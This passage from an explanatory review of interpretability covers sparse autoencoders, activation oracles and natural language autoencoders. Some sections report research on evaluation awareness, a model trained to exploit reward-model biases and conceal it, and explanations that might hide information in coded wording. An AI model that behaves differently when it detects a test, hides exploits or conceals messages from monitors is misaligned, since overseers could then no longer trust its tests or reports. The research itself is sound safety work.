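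All three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 active entries per token on average. To see what was missing, Templeton and colleagues checked whether the dictionaries had entries for things the model clearly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

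Whether a concept got its own entry depended largely on how often it appeared in text resembling the training data. Among the 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods tested in each category, a concept had an even chance of having an entry if it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N was the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

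A dictionary can still describe a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Many of the new entries in a larger dictionary split concepts that a smaller one already had. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Barez and colleagues list this splitting among the failures of SAEs, along with dead entries, duplicated entries, and dictionaries that differ between training runs.

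Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the missing part by replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the best available dictionary's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero, but they considered that baseline too easy to beat. They preferred to estimate how much training computation a model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

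Their error measurements also suggest that bigger dictionaries have a limit. With n entries in total and k active at a time, they fitted the error on GPT-4 with the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is expressed as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average, so it equals 1 minus the FVE. With 128 active entries, the formula gives an error of 0.28 for a dictionary of 1 million entries and 0.23 for one of 16 million. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second stays at 0.18. If the formula holds at all sizes, no dictionary with 128 active entries could reach an FVE above 0.82. This limit extrapolates far beyond the sizes the team tested, but the formula fit much better with a constant term than without one.

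### Every layer at once

Each of these results covers one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream after one layer makes up only about 2% of the residual-stream and cached values for each token. Open collections of SAEs cover many more layers. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, provides SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope provides them for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The collection itself has more than a trillion parameters.

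A set of dictionaries, one for each layer, covers every layer but makes the description very long. The Llama Scope SAEs use 50 active entries per token at each layer, which comes to 1.6 million for a 1,000-token prompt, each with a strength and a label to look up. Most of the list would be repetition, because the residual stream carries the same information from layer to layer. The dictionaries have no shared numbering, so the list wouldn't show which entries at layer 17 continue those at layer 16.

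Templeton and colleagues believe that training often spreads a feature across several layers, since it makes little difference whether, for instance, layer 17 or 18 computes it. Studying the residual stream helps, because it sums the contributions of all earlier layers. But if later layers compute part of a feature, a dictionary for the middle layer can find only the part that is already there.

### Dark matter

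In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for patterns in the errors Gemma Scope and Llama Scope made when reconstructing about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first tried to predict each error vector from the original activation by linear regression, which multiplies the activation by one fixed matrix. This should work well if the SAE simply lacks an entry for some direction. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the dictionary covers the first two but not the third. The SAE reconstructs the activation (4, 2, 3) as (4, 2, 0), with an error of (0, 0, 3). A matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly for every activation.

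The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variation explained in the main experiments. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this predictability. The rebuilt activations were about 10% too short, but if the regression had only corrected their length, its prediction would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, and it mostly pointed in other directions.

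Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger dictionaries with the same number of active entries had less linear error, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. In some other layers, nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

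To check whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ, the team trained a new SAE on each, using a dictionary for which the two were about the same size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its entries scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated labelling. These modest differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn, but it may still contain some.

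The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the rebuilt activation, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. If the nonlinear part were noise with no effect on later layers, adding it back would have made little difference.

SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as a meaningful change of the same size to a model's activations. Gurnee found in 2024 that the errors increased a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did, which raised some concern that they were unusually harmful. But random changes point in directions that real activations rarely take. When later researchers instead compared the errors with changes towards other real activations, the difference disappeared.

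Part of the error might come from the encoder choosing a poor combination of entries from a good dictionary, as in the A-and-B example. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They also tried to predict the nonlinear error from the dictionaries' descriptions of earlier parts of the model, which explained only 4 to 14% of it.

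### Rare, curved and dense features

The simplest explanation for the missing variance is that SAEs haven't yet learned the rarer features. The London boroughs, the frequency pattern and the steady fall in linear error all support this. But it doesn't explain why another part of the error stays the same as dictionaries get many times larger.

A second possibility is that some features aren't single directions. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in Llama and the open model Mistral, such as the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. In small recurrent networks, an older type of language-processing network, Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" features that don't lie in any flat subspace.

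A circle alone wouldn't cause a lasting reconstruction error, however. A dictionary with four entries pointing east, north, west and south can rebuild any point on a circle exactly, using at most two of them. The point at 30 degrees, for instance, is about 0.87 of east plus 0.5 of north. The FVE would be 1, but a reader would see four apparently separate features instead of one circle.

Shapes that curve through many dimensions are harder to cover, and they could also waste dictionary entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled this mathematically in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (a manifold is a curved surface of any dimension). In their model, an SAE can reduce its error more by covering a common curved feature with ever finer pieces than by learning a rare feature. A dictionary with millions of entries might then contain far fewer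 than a million distinct features. They did not settle whether this happens in real SAEs.

The third candidate is dense structure, meaning components present on nearly every token. An SAE can use only a few entries at a time, so it describes many small components poorly. If an activation consisted of 1,000 independent, normally distributed components of equal average size, the largest 60 on a given token would contain only about 32% of the variance. A larger dictionary could use entries that each combine several components, but it would improve very slowly. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for the constant term in their formula. That term falls from 0.20 with 32 active entries to 0.17 with 256, as this explanation predicts.

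SAEs usually learn some dense entries, which are active on a large share of tokens. These entries can describe meaningful structure, although many researchers had treated them as defects. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the activations that such entries described and trained new SAEs on the rest. Few new dense entries appeared, so the dense structure seems to come from the language model rather than the training method. Some of the entries tracked a token's position in the text, and others its part of speech. A sparsity rule penalises an SAE for describing properties such as position, which every token has.

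None of the three explanations has accounted for the whole error, and each calls for a different remedy. Rare features need larger dictionaries and more data, curved features need units that aren't directions, and dense features need an exception to the sparsity rule.

### Modelling activations without a dictionary

Another option is to drop the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of model used in many image generators, to produce realistic activations.

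Training mixes a real activation z with random noise ε to get (1 − t)z + tε, where t is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model takes the mixture and t as input and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. In one dimension, with z = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Moving from t = 0.5 back to t = 0 along that direction gives 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.5) = 2, the original value. The same mixture could have come from many pairs of activation and noise, so the model learns to predict the average direction and moves back in small steps. If it starts from pure noise, it ends at a new activation that resembles the real ones.

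Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets are in their averages and in how their numbers vary together. On the smaller Llama, the best diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 for two sets of real activations. Activations rebuilt by an SAE scored 1.99, even though rebuilding real activations is easier than generating new ones. On the larger Llama, the diffusion model's lead over the SAE was smaller, with scores of 5.93 and 6.91, compared with 2.60 for real activations.

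Both methods were also tested on rebuilding activations from the 8-billion-parameter model. The diffusion model reconstructed each activation from an equal mixture of that activation and noise. Using its output in the language model raised the loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the SAE. This shows that natural-looking activations can preserve behaviour well, but the diffusion model started from a noisy copy of the activation, whereas an SAE has to rebuild it from a short list of entries that people can try to name.

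Some of the diffusion model's internal units are interpretable. Luo and colleagues took 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether an athlete plays baseball, and for each one looked for the single unit that best separated the two answers. They scored each unit by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the single unit | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
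|---|---|---|
| SAE entries | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Numbers in the layer's output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Units in the diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The SAEs came last on both models, behind the raw numbers they were meant to clarify. In 2024, however, Gao and colleagues found that their dictionary entries beat the raw numbers of the residual stream on 61 similar tasks. The studies used different models, dictionaries and questions, so SAEs may be good at isolating some concepts and poor at others. The test also covers only concepts that the researchers chose beforehand, so it doesn't measure whether SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

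The diffusion model describes the state, but most of the model itself has not been interpreted. The researchers know what a few of its units respond to because they searched for those units, and the largest version trained on the smaller Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, more than that Llama itself. The diffusion model also treats each token separately and covers only one layer in the main experiments. At present it seems more useful for checking or correcting other methods. For example, when Luo and colleagues strengthened 500 random SAE entries to steer a model's output, the text matched the entries' labels better if the diffusion model first moved the altered activations back towards realistic ones. Steering may therefore sometimes fail because the activations are unrealistic rather than because the labels are wrong.

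### Are the dictionaries useful anyway?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE dictionaries, despite their gaps, are good enough for a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compares classifiers that used a few SAE entries with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Classifiers with enough SAE entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations removed about half of that difference.

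The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. SAE entries had still helped the team spot problems in its datasets, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The probe had the advantage of labelled examples of the thing to detect, which aren't always available. Templeton and colleagues had tried making probes from only the few examples they used to find a dictionary entry. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended, even where the dictionary entry succeeded. They concluded only that dictionaries may work better when examples are scarce.

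*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction in reply to the negative results. People can train probes for concepts they already know to look for, but can't use them to find unknown ones. This defence of dictionaries suits the goal of describing the whole state, because most of its contents are unknown in advance. It also makes the gaps more serious, because someone using a dictionary for discovery has no way of noticing a feature that lacks an entry.

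## Can activations be translated into plain language?

A dictionary can describe an activation only with the entries it has, but ordinary language can combine words in new ways to describe things that have no name. Since 2024, several groups have therefore tried to get one language model to put another's activations into words. Researchers call a model trained to do this a metamodel. The most developed metamodels, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), write fluent explanations of one layer's activations. A second model can reconstruct the activations from these explanations, recovering 60 to 80% of their variance, but many of the specific claims in the explanations are false.

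### Patching an activation into a prompt

The first methods needed no training. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, use a language model's existing ability to turn its own activations into words. Suppose a model has read a sentence about the Eiffel Tower that doesn't name the city. A researcher copies the activation at the last token, then runs the model on a new prompt, such as "X. The name of the city is", and replaces the activation at X with the copy. If the model continues with "Paris", the copied activation probably contained the city's name, or at least enough information to work it out.

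The result depends on which layer receives the copied activation, and the usual scoring is generous. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Following earlier work, they counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of the resulting texts. On this measure, Patchscopes correctly answered 38% of simple factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. It answered only about 10% correctly when they copied from one fixed layer into one other.

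### Training a model to answer questions

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, a set of questions about activations. The answers are already known because they come from the text that produced the activations. In one conversation, a user tells the assistant to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. One training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The reader, a fine-tuned language model, receives the activations and the question but not the conversation.

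Karvonen and colleagues extended this in 2025 with activation oracles. They also trained the reader on yes-or-no classification tasks and on predicting the text before or after a series of activations, a task that needs no labelled answers. Researchers can ask the oracle almost any question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the oracle's scores for the two words. It repeats the question with the words in the opposite order, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last.

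Predictive concept decoders, by Huang and colleagues, first convert the activation into a small set of active concepts. The decoder answers only from those concepts, so researchers can inspect what each answer depends on.

A question can suggest an answer. Anthropic researchers who trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 found that rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. In one test, an oracle had to explain Claude's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a reason about how memorable a brand name was. Someone also has to suspect what the state might contain before asking about it, so questions are of limited use for describing all of it.

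### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA describes an activation without a question and without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, built one each for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It has two parts:

- The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token, whose starting vector the software replaces with the activation. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
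- The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the explanation. A learned linear transformation then converts its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the activation and z is the explanation, training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

over many activations and many explanations sampled from the verbalizer. This is the same principle as in a sparse autoencoder, with prose in place of the list of active entries.

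Two plain copies of the target model can't do this at first. The verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word's starting vector, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. After this warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. The explanations then imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might represent, and the team acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

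The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbalizer writes two explanations. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the first, with a squared error of 0.08, and (0, 1) from the second, with a squared error of 0.40. The reward is higher when the error is lower, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first. The reconstructor also learns to estimate the activation more accurately from both explanations.

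The reward does not require the text to make sense. In early experiments without the warm start, some explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the team also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the writing it had learned in the warm start.

The finished NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount. The team scaled every activation to length 1 before training, so FVE does not measure errors in an activation's length.

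*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports an FVE of about 0.75 for an NLA at layer 42 of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The paper's two SAEs for the same layer, with dictionaries of 131,000 and 2.1 million entries, both reached about 0.71 with around 64 active entries per token. The small gap means little, because the scores come from different texts and the NLA's score ignores vector length. But a short passage of prose seems to preserve about as much of an activation as a list of 64 dictionary entries does.

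### Editing an explanation to change the output

A high FVE doesn't show that the model uses what an explanation describes. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and looked for matching changes in the model's output.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. In this explanation, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on the original and edited explanations, subtracted the first result from the second, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

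When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan, but not in Opus 4.6. The result may also have occurred simply because inserting the word "mouse" into the edit made the model more likely to write "mouse".

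Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token in the formula and added the resulting difference to the activation there. Odd answers became more common, and a random change had less effect. The edit didn't mention a number, so it must have affected a step before the choice of a word. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

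Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this activation influences the choice, but not that it represents a belief about rewards. The edit would have the same effect if the activation instead represented the task's instructions or a disposition to produce a certain kind of output. They also object more generally that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify an activation, so an explanation could work much like a passport number, which identifies a person without describing them.

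### Hidden codes and confabulation

An NLA could also hide information in the exact wording of its explanations, as the Alignment Research Center warned about reporters. Rewording an explanation would then make the reconstructor's estimate much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and these losses did not grow during training.

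Two other kinds of rewriting substantially lowered reconstruction accuracy. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it more coherent. The team expected this, because both remove information. But the second result also means that contradictory claims can help the reconstructor. Paraphrasing can't detect this kind of code, because a false claim is still there after translation into French.

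A confabulation is a specific claim in a generated explanation that is false or not grounded in the activation. Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. For example, one explanation stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when it did not. The NLAs produced such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant through training even as the FVE rose.

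Claims in the explanations about a text's theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims are at least somewhat related to the text. A claim is also more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. The team tried to detect false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the change in the reconstructor's error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

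All these checks concern the text, so they can't test the most interesting claims, which are about what the model represents but hasn't written. Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations mainly for recurring themes and look for separate evidence. In one case, this helped them find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began. The team suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

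Training can reduce the number of false claims NLAs make. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs built for the open model Qwen3-8B, with a short final training stage in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. But when the rewards were used throughout training, the explanations became vague. The rewards cover only claims that can be checked against the text, so the method might not make other claims more accurate.

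### Detecting evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether NLAs could detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, when the model's output doesn't mention it. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test.

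In a test to estimate the rate of false alarms, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested.

The researchers then tried to raise or lower the model's awareness of being tested. The NLA's measurements rose when they added a vector associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The measurements stayed the same or fell for all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

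These results show that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference need not be a belief that the model is being tested. An activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. This concern is reasonable because one flagged explanation only calls the text "consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a coding test).

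The method also misses things. In one evaluation, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model wrote about it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long. But the explanations did not mention testing even for tokens next to the words in which the model discussed it.

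### One layer, one token at a time

Each Claude NLA reads a single layer, which in most of the experiments was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Each explanation describes a single token's activation at that layer, so even an explanation with an FVE of 0.7 leaves out the other layers and the attention cache.

What a researcher finds can depend on which layer an NLA reads. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. It then trained the model to exploit these biases and hide this. AI agents that could read an NLA's explanations could discover the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text did not help them. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The explanations from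 an NLA trained on a later layer included specific biases but not reward models, which were the connection the agents needed to find.

Describing every activation would take a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer for a 1,000-token prompt takes half a million tokens. With an NLA for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, explaining the same prompt would take 16 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, even at one layer. Training also takes substantial computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

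Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. The extra layers helped it find concepts that the researchers had inserted in an early layer, and some secret words that Qwen models had learned not to reveal. But the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because adding other layers as targets brought no benefit. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer for describing what is in the other 27 layers only when that helps rebuild layer 24.

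They also tried averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens, so that one explanation could cover a longer passage. This works well for information that persists, such as the model's representation that it is making up a result, but badly for information concentrated at a few tokens, such as the secret words.

Their results also cast doubt on FVE as a measure of progress. During the first 100 training steps, explanations became much better at identifying the period a book was written in, or a technique for solving a maths problem. They then became worse at both, although the reconstructions continued to improve.

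Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at around the same time as Anthropic. The two follow-up studies on Qwen models are less independent, because Mossing and one of De Schamphelaere's co-authors also worked on the original NLA paper.

### Does the reader report its own knowledge?

A reader given an activation related to Paris could output that the city is in France either because the target model represents that fact or because the reader's own weights encode it. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA for this problem before Anthropic published its NLAs.

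The first experiment checked whether the standard tests require activations at all. On six kinds of factual question, the LatentQA reader for Llama and an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text were both right 64% of the time. With Ministral, another open model, the text alone gave 68% and the reader 61%. In a second experiment, a model was trained to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and another copy of Llama answered from the reconstruction. That copy matched or beat the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of question. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a reader has learned anything about the target model beyond the text that model was given.

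For a stricter test, the researchers invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, giving it facts the reader lacked. In one version, the facts fitted common associations with the people's names. In another, they shuffled the facts, and in a third, both the names and the facts were fantasy. The table shows how often each method correctly named a person's country.

| Facts that the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
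|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the LatentQA reader's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones, apparently because it inferred them from the names. In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the fantasy facts and the target hadn't. The reader answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact, although it could not have obtained the answers from the target.

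The evidence for guessing is strong, but the scores of zero are harder to interpret. In a later version of the fantasy test, with at most ten possible answers to each question, a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have contained much of this knowledge in a readable form. Guessing among ten answers would be right one time in ten, which accounts for part of the score in the reverse experiment.

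Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, worry more about text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that. The injectivity result makes this possible in principle for any question that can be answered from the text. The team wrote new training questions about what a model would do later in its reasoning that would be hard to answer from the text so far. They also gave the oracle five layers to read instead of one. With these and other changes, the oracle's average score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, and it invented fewer details.

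One of their tests supports the idea that oracles can add to what we learn from the text. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning. An older oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activation of the last token, and 2.10 when given the activations of the last 50. The second score was still low, but it was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it read the full text and answered the same question. However, the team once trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that single run strong evidence.

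Asking the oracle the same question several times helps identify which answers are guesses. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94% of the time, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

NLAs have some protection against these problems. The verbalizer doesn't receive a question that could suggest an answer, and its explanations are too short to reproduce a long context in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still accept that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. For example, they audited the Haiku 3.5 model using an NLA built from a copy of it, so the verbalizer had already learned about the fictional Oxford study that its explanations mentioned. The activation must have influenced the explanations somewhat,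 because those of a later layer did not mention reward models, but it might have supplied only a hint.

In the most direct reply, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself. The explanations therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the information was also in the text. The verbalizer may have become better at drawing conclusions from that information, and may have drawn some that Qwen hadn't.

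Successful predictions of behaviour would be more convincing, but the results are poor. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and several other methods gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking for an example instead of a description. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction and writes a text that should produce a similar activation in the target model.

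If v is the direction, x is the text and hₜ(x) is the target model's activation at token t of that text, the score is

s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over all tokens t

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

The team trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on 8 million pairs, each containing a direction from layer 42 and a text. Half the directions were activations, and half came from an SAE's dictionary. They then used reinforcement learning to reward texts with high cosines. An unmodified copy of Qwen computes the reward, so a plausible description that has no effect on the target model isn't rewarded. Anyone with the model can also check an example by running a forward pass on the text and comparing the activations. With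 an NLA, the only automatic check is the reconstructor, another trained model whose errors may match the verbalizer's.

On 486 activations from texts outside the training data, the metamodel clearly beat a search for the closest match in 10 million tokens of web text. The researchers first subtracted the average activation from every vector, because all activations share a large component.

| Source of the text | Average cosine |
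|---|---|
| Search of 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| NLA, one explanation | 0.57 |
| NLA, best of two | 0.61 |
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of eight | 0.82 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.85 |

Each doubling of the search added about 0.025 to the cosine. If that continued, the search would need nearly 2 billion tokens to match one text from the metamodel. The comparison with the NLA is less fair, because an NLA learns to describe activations, not to reproduce them in the target model. Even at the best possible length, a vector with a cosine of 0.82 to the target would account for only about two-thirds of the target's squared length.

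The forward pass verifies that a text activates a direction, but people still have to work out which property of the text is responsible. Sometimes the property is easy to identify. One passage described letters that stopped after a telegram, a ration book and a photograph, without naming the subject. Given the activation at the final full stop, the metamodel generated text about a man who didn't come back from "the war". At least one of eight generated texts named the unstated concept for 28% of 102 such passages. NLA explanations, which are harder to check, named it for 48%, but they were about four times as long.

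The texts are also too alike to show everything a feature responds to. When a language model wrote descriptions of SAE features from these texts, the descriptions matched only 38% of the other passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages.

The metamodel was tested on 512 features from an SAE that was not used in training. With eight texts per feature, it activated 89% of them, and for about 30%, its best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text. But 6.5% of the features stayed inactive even after 64 attempts. The metamodel failed more often on rare features and on those that depend on position or layout. With eight texts, it failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics.

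Texts that activate the missing features do exist, and a language model that saw real examples could write new ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the direction alone doesn't contain enough information about the context in which these features appear. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should have trouble with the same features, and better training wouldn't fix this as long as they read one direction at a time.

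## How much of the state can the model itself put into words?

At its last layer, a language model converts its activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see which words an activation makes the model more likely to output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of the activations that such words can describe accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, but much of the model's unwritten reasoning seems to depend on it.

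### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The conversion uses a matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token. The model rescales its final vector and multiplies it by each row to get that token's logit. The logit lens does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

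This works well in late layers. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concept with a different direction, and the readout becomes nonsense. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

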